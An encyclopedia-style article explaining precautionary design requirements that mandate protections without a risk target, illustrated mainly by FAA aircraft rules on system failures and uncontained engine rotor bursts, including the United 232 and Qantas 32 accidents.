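# Safety rules that require precautions without setting a risk target

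## What it means to require a precaution without a risk target

A precautionary design requirement obliges a designer to build protection against a hazard into a product, without requiring anyone to show how unlikely an accident is. For example, a rule that ships must carry lifeboats applies even if the owner can show that the ship is very unlikely to sink. Regulators use such rules for aircraft, nuclear reactors and factory machines, often alongside numerical limits on risk. They are also an option for artificial intelligence (AI), where people can often describe a failure they fear but can't say how likely it is.

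### Hazard, risk and risk target

Safety engineers distinguish between "hazard" and "risk", though everyday speech treats them as near synonyms. A hazard is something that can cause harm, however likely or unlikely, such as a tank of fuel, a spinning blade or a flight of stairs. Risk also takes into account how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. The OECD study *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* makes the same distinction and advises analysing the hazard before the risk.

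Many engineers combine the two parts of risk by multiplying them. If a machine has several possible harmful outcomes, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and severities s₁, s₂ and so on, then

risk = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + …

Risk here means the expected value of harm. *Definitions and Terminology*, a glossary of system safety, traces this definition to a 1711 paper by the mathematician Abraham de Moivre. Suppose that each year a machine has one chance in 10,000 of killing one person and one chance in a million of killing fifty. The expected harm is 0.0001 + 0.00005 = 0.00015 deaths a year, or about one death every 6,700 years.

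A risk target is a stated maximum for a probability or an expected harm, and the designer must show that the design stays under it. If the target for this machine were one death in 10,000 years, the machine would not meet it. A precautionary design requirement for the same machine might read "put a guard over the blade", and an inspector could check for the guard by looking.

The two rules require different evidence. To meet a risk target, the designer needs failure rates, operating hours and an argument that the failures in the calculation are independent. To meet a precautionary design requirement, the designer shows that the protection is present and works. Some risk, called residual risk, always remains, and a purely precautionary rule doesn't require anyone to estimate its size. This is a weakness, because a design can comply even if the precaution adds very little safety for its cost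 or leaves a great deal of danger in place.

### The probability scheme for aircraft systems

A good example of a rule with a risk target is the US regulation on the systems of large passenger aircraft, section 25.1309 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR 25.1309). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, issued the current text in *System Safety Assessments* (2024). The regulation covers "failure conditions", which are states of the aircraft caused by one or more failures or errors. It requires conditions with worse effects to be rarer.

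The binding text expresses rarity only in words. The standard for catastrophes is "extremely improbable", which means that nobody expects the condition to occur during the entire operational life of all aircraft of the type. The figures come from FAA guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024). Such guidance is called a means of compliance because it describes one accepted way to satisfy a rule, but it is not binding.

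| Severity | Typical effect | Allowed frequency in words | Guidance figure per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margin, possibly injuries | Remote | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | Extremely remote | About 1 in 10 million or less |
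| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 1 in 1 billion or less |

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, logs 90 million hours. If a catastrophic condition has a probability of exactly one in a billion per hour, the chance of it occurring even once in that time is less than one in ten.

The one-in-a-billion figure dates from the 1960s, when British regulators were preparing to certify Concorde. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that the aircraft's own systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a ceiling of one in ten million per flight hour for all system-related catastrophes together. Adding up every such hazard on an aircraft proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that there were no more than a hundred and gave each an equal share of the ceiling,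 or one in a billion. The FAA has kept the number because safety in service has been acceptable, but it warns that the number is not an accident-rate goal. Meeting the number is also not enough if experience indicates that the hazard can occur.

Alongside this scheme, the same paragraph of the regulation sets a different kind of requirement, that no single failure may result in a catastrophic condition. The designer must assume that any one element, component or connection will fail during any one flight, "regardless of its probability", and the aircraft must survive this assumed failure.

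A design can easily pass the probability test and still break the single-failure rule. An example is a single valve that fails once in ten billion hours but whose failure would destroy the aircraft. Suppose the design instead has two valves, either of which can keep the aircraft flying, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. The chance of losing both on a one-hour flight is also one in ten billion, but this design is acceptable, provided that nothing can disable both valves together. The FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent.

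Designers meet the rule through fail-safe design. Its techniques include backup systems, isolation of one system from another, warnings to the crew, and features that make a part fail in a harmless way. The guidance lists eleven such techniques and says that using only one is seldom adequate.

An applicant may leave out a failure only if any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude without reservation that it would not happen, and may not use probabilistic methods to reach that conclusion. Probability does matter in one case, because the designer need not combine a single failure with outside conditions, such as weather, that are extremely remote.

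So one short regulation contains both a risk target and a precautionary design requirement. It also exempts several hazards from its probability scheme, including engine rotor bursts, which a separate rule covers.

### How the single-failure rule survived the arrival of numbers

The rule for airplane equipment required a precaution before it set any risk target. The 1964 wording, which the FAA's *Equipment systems and installations* (2022) preserves, required only that equipment "be designed to prevent hazards to the airplane if they malfunction or fail". It included no severity classes or probabilities. Manufacturers normally showed compliance by considering one failure at a time.

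That became hard to defend as aircraft systems grew more critical and more interconnected, because several failures could now exist at once and the old rule couldn't settle how many an aircraft should have to survive. According to the background section of the FAA's *Safety Assessment of Powerplant Installations* (2024), the agency proposed in 1968 to base the answer on an inverse relation between the probability of a failure condition and its severity, and adopted the idea in 1970. This was sensible, because without some notion of likelihood, a designer who has dealt with every pair of failures has no reason to stop there rather than go on to every triple.

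While the FAA was drafting its 1982 guidance, the first on the new rule, engine specialists in the agency and in industry objected to using a hazard's rarity to justify exposing people to it when practical means could eliminate or reduce it, though they accepted the average risk on a typical flight as a fair guide to how much redundancy a design needs. They saw too that nothing limited how far an applicant could rely on a low probability, so a manufacturer might use one to win approval for the kind of catastrophic single failure that US rules had prohibited since the early 1950s.

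*Safe Design*, an essay on engineering practice, uses the Titanic as an example, arguing that dividing the hull into watertight compartments was no excuse for reducing the lifeboats. The specialists make the same kind of argument. Theirs depends heavily on the word "practical", since almost any hazard can be reduced further by spending more. British law uses the test of what is "reasonably practicable" to decide where to stop.

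The specialists largely got their way. In 1977 the FAA rewrote its engine-installation rule, 14 CFR 25.901(c), so that no single failure or probable combination of failures could jeopardise safe operation. The rule still used probability for combinations, and for structural parts whose failure was "extremely remote". The rewrite led to decades of dispute over whether the general rule, 25.1309, still applied to engines, and the two rules used different terms. The older version of the general rule, reproduced in LegalFix's *Equipment, systems, and installations*, required catastrophic conditions to be extremely improbable and did not mention single failures in that clause. The FAA did not bring the two rules together until 2024, when it added the single-failure ban to 25.1309 and made the engine rule refer to it.

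Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, argue that probabilistic analysis and safety factors complement each other in engineering generally, which is roughly the position aviation reached. A safety factor is a margin of strength beyond the load a designer expects. Doorn and Hansson consider probabilistic analysis useful for setting priorities and judging what a safety measure achieves, and safety factors indispensable against dangers that have no meaningful probability.

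### Three things it is easily confused with

The name is easily confused with the precautionary principle, a much broader idea from environmental law and policy. Under its best-known wording, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The 1998 Wingspread statement, by about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists, goes further by putting the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* includes both, and the OECD cites a count of at least 19 definitions of the principle.

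These versions all involve scientific doubt, such as doubt about whether a substance causes a disease. Regulators once faced that question about asbestos and lung disease, and by the time they had the answer, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. The decision is usually whether to permit, restrict or ban something. Sweden's Environmental Protection Act of 1969, an early example, let the authorities impose protective measures or a ban without showing that harm would occur, as long as the risk was not too remote.

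A precautionary design requirement normally applies after the authorities have allowed the activity, as they have with aircraft and staircases. Nobody doubts that components fail or that people trip, but there may be no trustworthy figure for how often. The single-failure rule applies even to a designer who has excellent failure data. In this it differs from the precautionary principle, which, on the OECD's account, does not apply where the desired level of protection is defined and the risk of harm can be quantified.

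The distinction between the precautionary principle and a design requirement is not completely clear. The philosopher David Resnik's version of the principle, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses, calls for reasonable measures against plausible and serious threats, and it would recommend handrails in many places. But the principle is advice to people who make decisions about threats, and a design requirement is one of the rules they might write.

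Rules that require only a management process are another related type. *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter in a study by the US National Academies, classifies legal commands by whether they prescribe a means or an end, and whether they aim at one contributor to a problem or at the whole problem. An order to analyse threats and run a safety management programme prescribes a means and aims at the whole problem. Such an order can produce excellent precautions because it leaves the choice to managers who study their own operations, but it requires no particular precaution and sets no limit on risk. A factory could carry out a careful analysis, file it and still leave a blade unguarded, which would breach a rule that required a guard.

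Performance rules state a measurable outcome and leave the means open. The National Academies' examples are a limit on sulphur dioxide emissions and a demonstration that everyone can leave a building within a set time. A risk target is a performance rule whose required outcome is a probability or an expected harm. Many rules mix the types, such as those requiring protective equipment that has passed tests for fire and impact resistance. The pass marks in those tests don't turn the precaution into a risk target, because they specify how well the equipment must protect and have no bearing on how often accidents happen.

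The single-failure rule is hard to classify because it states a result, survival after any one failure, and lets the designer decide how to achieve it. The FAA describes 25.1309 as performance-based, and in a clause on hidden failures it avoided the European regulator's word "redundancy" so that no one would read the clause as prescribing a design. The rule still counts as a precautionary design requirement because it specifies in advance that the design must survive any single failure, however improbable that failure is.

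### A seat belt, a handrail and a speed limit

A rule that every car must have seat belts clearly fits the definition. It requires protection in the vehicle for when a crash happens, and a manufacturer cannot avoid it by proving that its customers rarely crash. A rule that drivers must *wear* the belt also requires a precaution, but it governs drivers' conduct, so a car designer can neither comply with it nor break it. The National Academies note that in the United States a federal agency sets the standards for how automakers build cars, while the states control the wearing of belts.

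A handrail rule also requires a precaution without setting a risk target. The rule is based on the assumption that somebody will eventually stumble, and it requires the builder to provide something to grab, without anyone having to estimate falls per thousand descents. A building code may set the height of the rail, but that number describes the rail rather than the risk of falling, and the builder can check it with a tape measure. The precaution can work before anything goes wrong as well as after, since a handrail prevents some stumbles and stops others from becoming falls.

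A speed limit is not a rule of this kind, because it restricts how people use the road and does not require anything to be built into the vehicle. It does reduce risk, probably more effectively than many design rules, and the number in it is a speed rather than a risk target. A law requiring lorries to carry a device that physically prevents them from exceeding the same speed would qualify, because the manufacturer would have to install the protection regardless of how likely a particular driver was to speed.

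## The aviation rule on bursting engine rotors

Bursting engine rotors are among the hazards the FAA exempts from its probability scheme for aircraft systems. The rule covering them, 14 CFR 25.903(d)(1), requires manufacturers of large passenger aircraft to take "design precautions" to "minimize the hazards to the airplane" if an engine rotor fails or a fire inside the engine burns through its case. It sets no limit on how often rotors may burst or how often a burst may bring down an aircraft.

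The rotor, the spinning part of a jet engine, consists of heavy metal discs on a shaft, with blades around the rim of each disc. The fan and compressor discs at the front push air into the engine, and the turbine discs behind them take energy from the hot gas to keep the rotor turning. If a disc breaks, the pieces fly outwards. Engineers call a rotor failure "uncontained" if fragments escape from the engine and could be dangerous.

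### Why an engine case can hold a blade but not a disc

The FAA requires an engine's case to contain the debris if any single compressor or turbine blade fails, according to its *United Airlines Flight 232, N1819U*, an account of the accident that tested the rotor rule most severely. Containing a broken disc is impractical because the pieces have so much energy, so the FAA instead requires discs strong enough that nobody expects one to fail during the life of the whole engine fleet.

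A moving fragment's energy is ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed. A third of a disc takes a third of the blades with it, so it strikes the case with far more energy than a single blade. A case that could stop it would have to be very heavy, and around the turbine it would also have to stay strong while very hot. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and makes recommendations to the FAA, reported in *Safety Recommendation(s) A-82-38 and -39* (1982) that nobody seemed able to develop a material that was light, tolerated the heat and stopped the most energetic fragments, and that the US government had stopped actively pursuing the research.

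So the engine manufacturer tries to prevent the disc from breaking, and the aircraft manufacturer has to assume that it breaks anyway.

### The fragments a designer must assume

The requirement to "minimize the hazards" does not specify how big the fragments are or where they go. The FAA gives those details in guidance, currently AC 20-128A, *Design Considerations for Minimizing Hazards Caused by Uncontained Turbine Engine* (1997). Like the guidance on system failures, it is a means of compliance and is not binding.

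The FAA assumes that a rotor will fail. It bases this assumption on service experience, where rotors have failed because of birds, corrosion, flawed metal, faulty overhauls and missed inspections, among other causes. Failure analysis did not readily predict many of these causes, so designers can't count on anticipating every one.

The designer then works with a standard set of fragments:

| Fragment | Assumed size | Spread to either side of the disc's plane |
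|---|---|---|
| One-third disc | A third of the disc, with a third of the blade height still attached | 3 degrees |
| Intermediate | Up to a third of the radius of the disc and blades, with a thirtieth of their mass | 5 degrees |
| Fan blade | The outer third of a blade | 15 degrees |
| Small | Up to the outer half of a blade (other than a fan blade) | 15 degrees |

A fragment can leave the engine in any direction around the shaft, but it stays fairly close to the plane in which the disc was spinning. The spread angle is the angle by which it may stray forwards or backwards from that plane. Five metres from the shaft, a fragment is about 26 centimetres out of the plane if it strays by 3 degrees, 44 centimetres at 5 degrees and 1.3 metres at 15 degrees. The danger zone for large fragments from each disc is therefore a fairly narrow band around the aircraft, widened somewhat by the size of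 the fragment. Designers can draw these bands on a plan of the aircraft and see which pipes and cables cross them.

Small fragments are numerous but easier to stop. In service, the aluminium skin of the pressurised cabin or the underside of the wing has typically stopped all of them except one of the most energetic. Lighter structures, such as fairings and control surfaces, have let through about two fragments for every 80 blades on the failed disc (2.5%).

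A manufacturer may use a different set of fragments if tests or service experience justify the change. It may also replace the one-third and intermediate fragments with a single one-third piece with a spread angle of 5 degrees.

### Locating, duplicating and shielding

The FAA first recommends putting critical parts outside the debris zone. If a part has to lie inside the zone, the designer should duplicate it and separate the copies, or protect it. Structure that the aircraft needs anyway, such as a wing skin, can protect the part, or the designer can add a shield. A manufacturer that relies on a shield must show by testing, or by analysis supported by test data, that the shield and its mountings will hold.

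This order makes sense because a shield stops fragments only up to a certain energy, while a part outside the debris path is safe whatever the fragment's energy, if the assumed path is right.

How far apart the copies should be depends on the fragment. The FAA has accepted a gap of half a blade's length against a single small fragment, as long as solid structure shields at least one copy. Against a third of a disc, the control cables for the remaining engines should be a whole fragment's width apart, "or the maximum extent possible", which may be less than that width in a cramped part of the aircraft.

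The recommendations on fuel are the most detailed, since a burst can both start a fire and disable the fire extinguisher. Engine extinguishers rely on a compartment with a fixed volume and a known airflow, and a burst may tear the compartment open. Cutting off the fuel may then be the only way to stop the fire. The FAA therefore recommends placing the shut-off valves outside the debris zone, and duplicating and separating any valve controls that have to pass through it.

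Where a fuel tank lies above an engine and in the path of the larger fragments, the designer can shield it or leave a "dry bay", a section without fuel. The bay must be big enough to keep fuel from a pierced tank away from the engine and anything else that could ignite it. A gap of ten inches between dripping fuel and the ignition sources of the engine housing is acceptable. The designer doesn't need to add protection against fuel that spills into the airstream and away from the aircraft. The aircraft must also keep enough fuel to finish the flight or divert safely, so the crew need a way to isolate the reserves from a damaged tank.

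For flight controls, the aircraft must remain controllable after a single third of a disc has struck it. If several cables or actuators can perform the same function, the designer should arrange them so that this fragment can't disable all of them. The fragment also shouldn't disable all the essential hydraulic systems, which use pressurised fluid to move the controls. It should be possible to isolate any essential hydraulic supply that crosses the debris zone, so that a cut pipe doesn't drain the fluid needed elsewhere.

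The FAA also takes practicality into account. The cockpit of a large airliner should lie outside the 15-degree zone of every disc that could burst, unless there is adequate shielding. For some smaller aircraft, where this would be impractical, the FAA accepts a 5-degree zone instead.

### Ratios that apply only after the burst

Even with these precautions, some paths through the aircraft will still be fatal. The FAA asks the manufacturer of a large aircraft to estimate how many, and gives three "hazard ratios" to compare the answer with:

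- no more than a 1 in 20 chance of catastrophe if a single third of a disc is released
- no more than 1 in 40 for an intermediate fragment
- no more than 1 in 10 if three thirds of a disc fly off in random directions and hit duplicated systems (this case applies only where every copy of a system has some part near the engine).

All of these are conditional probabilities, meaning that they give the chance of losing the aircraft once the burst has happened. The user's manual attached to the FAA's *AC 20-128A* (1997) tells the analyst to give the failure of each rotor stage a probability of 1.0. Written out,

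chance of catastrophe per hour = chance of a burst per hour × chance of catastrophe given a burst

and the ratios limit only the last term. If an engine manufacturer made bursts ten times rarer, the aircraft manufacturer would still have to aim for 1 in 20. Under a risk target for the whole product, it could have used the rarer bursts to excuse a worse layout.

To estimate the last term, the analyst traces each fragment's possible paths on drawings of the aircraft. Suppose a third of a disc would cut both copies of a vital cable if it left the engine anywhere within an arc of 36 degrees. Every direction around the shaft is equally likely, so the chance of cutting both copies is 36/360, or 1 in 10. Suppose too that losing the cable is catastrophic only after the pilots can no longer safely stop the take-off and before they first reduce power. According to the manual, 20% of failures occur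 in that phase. The chance of catastrophe from this cable is then 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, or 1 in 50. The analyst adds up these chances for each disc and averages the totals over all the discs and engines.

An acceptable average could still include one very dangerous disc, so the FAA generally limits each disc to twice the stated ratio. This limits the effect on safety if a particular disc design is faulty and fails repeatedly.

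Most of the assumptions the FAA lists from past analyses are pessimistic. For example, the analyst treats a large fragment as having infinite energy, so that it cuts every unprotected pipe and cable in its path. The FAA describes the list as conservative, but the list also includes an assumption that favours the designer: a fragment that pierces a fuel tank in flight won't make the tank explode.

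The FAA calls the ratios design goals, although they look like risk targets, and says that manufacturers should not treat them as absolute. It accepts that some aircraft may be unable to reach them because of their size or shape. It derived the numbers from airliners that already had practical precautions, rather than from a judgement about how much danger passengers should accept. A manufacturer that meets the ratios must still have taken the practical precautions, and the calculation is meant to measure the risk that remains after them.

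### How often rotors have burst

According to FAA figures, commercial aircraft had 676 uncontained rotor failures in 1,089.6 million engine hours from 1962 to 1989, or about 6.2 per 10 million engine hours. In 93 cases the damage was significant but the aircraft could fly on and land safely. Another 15 cases, or about 1.4 per 100 million engine hours, were severe, involving a crash landing, critical injuries, deaths or the loss of the aircraft.

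The severe events occurred at roughly 14 times the guidance figure for a catastrophic system failure, which is about one in a billion per flight hour. This comparison is rough. The event rate is per engine hour, so the rate per flight hour for an aircraft with two engines would be about twice as high, which widens the gap. But these fleets are old, and the rate for modern engines may well be lower. The guidance figure also applies to each failure condition separately, and a severe event in these statistics did not necessarily kill anyone.

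An aircraft that exactly met the FAA's ratio of one catastrophe in 20 disc failures would probably still have exceeded one catastrophe per billion hours. For 1976 to 1983, the NTSB's *United Airlines Flight 232, McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10* (1990) counts 52 disc failures among about 200 uncontained events. If a quarter of all uncontained failures were disc failures, and one in 20 of those was catastrophic, there would be about eight catastrophes per billion engine hours.

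The failures also did not become much rarer. The NTSB's 1982 letter gives a rate of 0.66 per million engine hours for 1962 to 1975, and the FAA's totals imply a rate of about 0.60 for 1976 to 1989. The NTSB expected similar rates to continue unless engine reliability improved dramatically, and concluded that this made the precautions in the aircraft more important.

### United Airlines Flight 232

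On 19 July 1989, a United Airlines DC-10 left Denver for Chicago with 296 people on board. The DC-10, built by McDonnell Douglas, has one engine under each wing and a third in the tail. About 67 minutes after take-off, the large fan disc at the front of the tail engine broke apart. The crew heard a bang, and the gauges for all three hydraulic systems soon read zero.

The control surfaces of a DC-10 are too heavily loaded for a pilot to move by hand, so the aircraft needs at least one working hydraulic system. It had three, each with its own fluid and with pumps on a different engine. Backup motors could pass power from one system to another without mixing the fluids. In an emergency, a generator driven by the passing air could power another pump. The crew deployed the generator, but the pump could not work without fluid.

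The designers had considered engine fragments. According to the NTSB, they ran the first system's pipes down the left side of the fuselage and the third system's down the right. In the tail, they stopped the third system's pipes short of the area most exposed to the tail engine. But the tail had little room, and in places the pipes ran close together. The FAA describes the systems as functionally isolated but vulnerable to a single event because of their proximity.

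Fragments cut the pipes of the first and third systems in the right half of the horizontal tail. Investigators found traces of titanium alloy on the severed ends, and the engine was the only thing near the pipes that contained that metal. The second system's pumps were on the tail engine, directly below the fan, and the engine tore away parts of that system as it broke up. Because a burst was very likely to destroy the system attached to the engine, the aircraft effectively had two hydraulic systems rather than three for this kind of failure.

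The pilots steered with the two remaining engines. More thrust on one side made the aircraft turn, and changing the thrust on both sides made it climb or descend. A DC-10 instructor travelling as a passenger came forward and worked the throttles. The aircraft kept pitching up and down about once a minute, and a change of thrust could take 20 to 40 seconds to have its full effect, so the crew had to guess well ahead how much thrust they would need at touchdown.

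They reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, 44 minutes after the burst. The aircraft came down at about 215 knots, far too fast, and its right wingtip struck the ground first. The aircraft then broke up and caught fire. The official toll of 111 dead excludes a passenger who died of injuries 31 days later. The other 184 people survived. The NTSB later tested the landing in a simulator with experienced DC-10 pilots and found that no training could have prepared a crew to land safely.

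The cause was a flaw in the disc's titanium, present since its manufacture in 1971. A crack grew from the flaw over 15,503 flights. Inspectors passed the disc at all six inspections, although by the last one, 760 flights before the accident, the crack was about half an inch long and they should have been able to find it. Tests by General Electric, the engine's manufacturer, had shown that a disc without defects could last 54,000 flights without starting to crack, and the FAA had approved a life of 18,000. But nobody was required to allow for a flaw in the metal too small to detect. The evidence for the disc's strength applied only to discs made properly, so it was sensible to protect the aircraft separately.

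### Whether the DC-10 broke the rule

The NTSB concluded that the manufacturer had certificated the aircraft according to the regulations that applied to it, which differed slightly from the present ones.

The 1965 version of 25.903(d) required precautions to minimise the probability that a turbine rotor failure would jeopardise safety. A manufacturer could omit these protections for the aircraft if the engine's certificate stated that the rotor could withstand abnormal speeds, temperatures and vibration, and the engine's systems gave reasonable assurance that the rotor would stay within its limits.

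The FAA was already revising this rule when McDonnell Douglas applied for certification of the DC-10, and it considered the existing text inadequate for the new aircraft. In January 1970 it imposed a special condition, an extra requirement for one aircraft type. The DC-10 had to have design features "to minimize hazardous damage to the airplane" after a rotor failure, with no exception for strong rotors. The FAA put a similar requirement into 25.903(d)(1) in an amendment that did not apply to the DC-10.

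Douglas replied to the FAA on 1 July 1970 that it had isolated and arranged the engines and systems so that the probability of one failure harming the others was "extremely remote". The FAA accepted this sixteen days later.

Douglas had answered a requirement to limit damage with a statement about probability. It is not clear whether "extremely remote" meant that a burst was unlikely or that debris from a burst was unlikely to hit anything vital. The second claim would have addressed the requirement, but checking it would have required assuming a fragment size and path. The special condition required Douglas to assume a burst but did not specify these details, and neither the FAA nor the industry had published values for them.

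The NTSB did criticise the design, writing that in retrospect Douglas should have protected the hydraulic systems better and the certification requirements should have given more weight to random engine debris. But in its statement of probable cause, the NTSB concentrated on United's inspections and mentioned the design only to note that the debris exceeded the protection provided.

One member, Jim Burnett, dissented. He wanted the probable cause to include Douglas's failure to allow for random debris, with the FAA's certification process as a contributing cause. He argued that the burst was foreseeable, though remote, and that neither Douglas nor the FAA was entitled to dismiss it when reasonable and feasible ways to reduce the damage existed. As evidence, he cited the changes Douglas readily made afterwards.

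Douglas's main change was to add a valve to the third hydraulic system, ahead of the tail, that closes automatically if the fluid runs low. If debris cuts the pipes in the tail, the valve saves enough fluid for limited control of the aircraft. The FAA required the modification on the whole DC-10 fleet by July 1991. The NTSB noted that it added no protection against failures involving the wing engines, and that a leak in the third system could cut off that system's power to the tail when the other two were working normally.

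Burnett's argument is persuasive on the principle, because the special condition did not excuse a manufacturer whose engines rarely burst. It is harder to judge what Douglas should have known in 1970, because hindsight makes it easy to see where a valve was needed. The case for fitting one before 1989 is much stronger. In 1973, debris from a DC-10 engine damaged two of the aircraft's three hydraulic systems over New Mexico. On 22 September 1981, an engine failure on a DC-10 at Miami knocked out two of three systems, and another on a Lockheed L-1011 near New York knocked out three of four. All three aircraft landed or stopped safely, although one passenger died in the 1973 accident after debris broke a cabin window.

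### The guidance came late and the rule stayed the same

The Miami failure led to the NTSB's 1982 letter, which Burnett signed as chairman. In it, the NTSB pointed out that 25.903(d)(1) was general and that the FAA had published no guidance on how to comply. The FAA had asked for comments on a draft circular in January 1981 but had not issued it. The NTSB asked the FAA to speed up work on the circular and to base the assumed fragments on the worst damage seen in service, not typical damage.

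The FAA published the first version of the circular in March 1988, six years later. Much of it, including the spread angles and the advice on shields, was already in an internal order from November 1975, which the FAA had distributed only to its own offices. Manufacturers had no published interpretation of the rule for almost 20 years, while they were developing most of the world's wide-body airliners.

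Flight 232 crashed sixteen months after the circular appeared, and the damage didn't match the circular's predictions. In *Safety Recommendation A-90-167 through 175* (1990), the NTSB told the FAA that the spread angles might be too small for large pieces of a fan disc, partly because a fragment can tilt out of the disc's plane as it breaks away. The circular also assumed that a disc breaks into three pieces and that only one enters the aircraft. The NTSB asked the FAA to revise the circular using evidence from the Sioux City crash. It wanted engine manufacturers to supply data on fragments, but warned that a company trying to sell a new engine might underestimate how badly the engine could fail.

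The FAA revised the circular through an advisory committee that included industry members. Mack (1995), writing from Boeing on the committee's behalf, sent the final draft to the FAA, which issued it in 1997 as AC 20-128A. The one-third disc remained the largest fragment in the model, although the Sioux City disc had broken into two large pieces and several smaller ones.

The FAA did not change Part 25, the rules for large aircraft that include 25.903(d)(1). This is defensible, since the wording already required protection against a burst and the failure had been in how people interpreted it. Changing the rule might also have written one set of assumed fragments into law just as the evidence was showing them to be wrong. But leaving the rule unchanged kept all the detail in a non-binding document. The FAA did issue binding orders for the DC-10 itself. After the order for the valve, it issued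 another in 1995 that required further changes to keep the aircraft controllable after catastrophic damage to all its hydraulics. That order followed the work of an industry task force that was told to look for other means of control regardless of the probability of losing the normal ones.

What counts as "practical" remained unresolved. In *Uncontained Engine Failure Review* (2001), the FAA asked its advisory committee to fix known shortfalls in the circular and to find a way to decide whether a controversial precaution was practicable, with cost estimates. The committee had until November 2003. In November 2002 the industry asked for a moratorium on lower-priority tasks to save resources, and the FAA agreed, including this task in the moratorium. The FAA's file on the task contains no recommendation from the committee.

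### Qantas Flight 32

A burst on a much newer aircraft tested the precautions again on 4 November 2010. A turbine disc broke apart in one of the four engines of a Qantas Airbus A380 climbing out of Singapore with 469 people on board. In its report, *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA* (2013), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) traced the failure to a badly machined oil pipe. The pipe cracked and leaked, and the resulting fire separated the disc from its shaft. No longer held back by the shaft, the disc sped up until it broke.

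The pieces went through the left wing. They tore open a fuel tank and cut large bundles of electrical wiring, according to Lacagnina's *Uncontained Failure* (2013). Many systems failed, but the crew returned to Singapore and landed safely. Nobody on board was hurt, and two people on the ground reportedly had minor injuries.

This was the outcome that 25.903(d)(1) is meant to produce, but a single safe landing is only weak evidence that the precautions work, because most uncontained failures were survivable even before the FAA published any guidance. It is more informative that the damage exceeded what the manufacturer had modelled in its safety analysis. The ATSB treated this as a safety issue in aircraft standards and recommended that the European and US regulators review the damage and update their guidance. As at Sioux City, the real failure was worse than the assumed one, although this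 time the aircraft could still fly.

The FAA has not replaced its guidance since then. It worked with the industry on a further revision, but still lists the 1997 circular as active. AAWG (2016), an aviation working group's recommendations on rotor bursts, cites the same edition. A manufacturer can still depart from the standard fragments where better evidence exists, but the circular does not reflect what happened to the A380.

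Discs have continued to burst. The FAA proposed one set of inspections after a turbine disc failed on an International Aero Engines V2533 engine and sent debris through the engine's outer cover. In June 2025 the FAA (2025) proposed more inspections, and the removal of some parts, for several Pratt & Whitney engines. A new analysis had found that flaws in the parts' powdered nickel alloy could make them fail much earlier than previously determined.

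## Hazards whose probability cannot be shown

The rule on bursting rotors sets no limit on how often a disc may burst. A regulator might omit such a limit because nobody could show whether a new design meets it. A probability can be impossible to show for several reasons, which call for different responses.

### Why a probability may be missing

In the simplest case, the product is too new to have a service record. Under FAA guidance, the manufacturer of a completely new type of engine may have to use component tests and experience with related technology to estimate how often it will shut down in flight. This problem shrinks as the product builds up operating hours, so a regulator could reasonably ask for extra precautions at first and relax them later.

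In other cases there is plenty of data, but it is of little use for predicting how the next design will perform. The FAA has decades of statistics on rotor failures, whose causes range from birds to missed inspections. A manufacturer can use the average for past engines to estimate roughly what to expect from engines in general, but not to determine which of those causes will affect a new disc or whether the disc is better than average.

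Deliberate acts are different again, because the attacker chooses when and how to cause harm. The chance that someone will put a bomb on an aircraft depends on politics and airport security, and an attacker who learns of one protection may look for a way around it. A low rate in the past is therefore weak evidence about the future. Engineers can more easily estimate an aircraft's chance of surviving an explosion once it has happened, much as the FAA's ratios for rotor bursts assume that a burst has already occurred.

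Design faults, including those in computer programs, cause a fourth problem. Light bulbs of the same model fail at different times because each has its own small defects, and an engineer who tests enough of them can predict how often the rest will fail. Copies of a program all contain the same faults from the start and don't wear out. They fail when they receive an input that triggers a fault, which may happen at any time or never. Correcting the fault produces a slightly different program with no failure record of its own.

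There is also a situation that looks similar but isn't, where the rate is known and no practical design meets the target. According to the FAA, jet engines shut down in flight between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 engine hours. Suppose an aircraft has two engines that fail independently at the better of these rates. On a ten-hour flight, the chance of losing both is (10 × 1/100,000)², or one in 100 million, which works out at one in a billion per flight hour. This only just meets the guidance figure for a catastrophe. At the worse rate, the chance is 100 times higher. (The calculation is somewhat pessimistic, since the crew would divert after the first failure.)

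The FAA acknowledges that the predicted rates for some engines may not meet the figure, but it accepts typical modern turbine engines without any calculation because the service experience behind its guidance already included shutdowns and because engines have kept improving. This is a decision to tolerate a known risk, and it should be defended as one. A manufacturer or regulator who said here that the probability "cannot be shown" would be hiding an unfavorable estimate. Rotor bursts partly belong in this category too, since even an aircraft that met the FAA's ratios would probably have exceeded a probability of one in a billion on the historical figures.

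### Exceptions in US aviation law

The FAA's rule on engine safety analysis, 14 CFR 33.75, includes an explicit exception for failures that nobody can quantify. Its current text comes from the FAA's *Airworthiness Standards* (2007). The manufacturer must predict that "hazardous engine effects", such as an uncontrolled fire, the escape of high-energy debris or being completely unable to shut the engine down, will be "extremely remote", which means a probability between one in 10 million and one in a billion per engine flight hour. If the estimates for individual failures are too imprecise to add up, the manufacturer may show instead that no single failure will cause a hazardous effect more than once in 100 million hours.

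Even under this part of the rule, the FAA accepts that "absolute proof is not possible" for such low probabilities. It lets the manufacturer rely on engineering judgement and previous experience, combined with sound design and testing methods.

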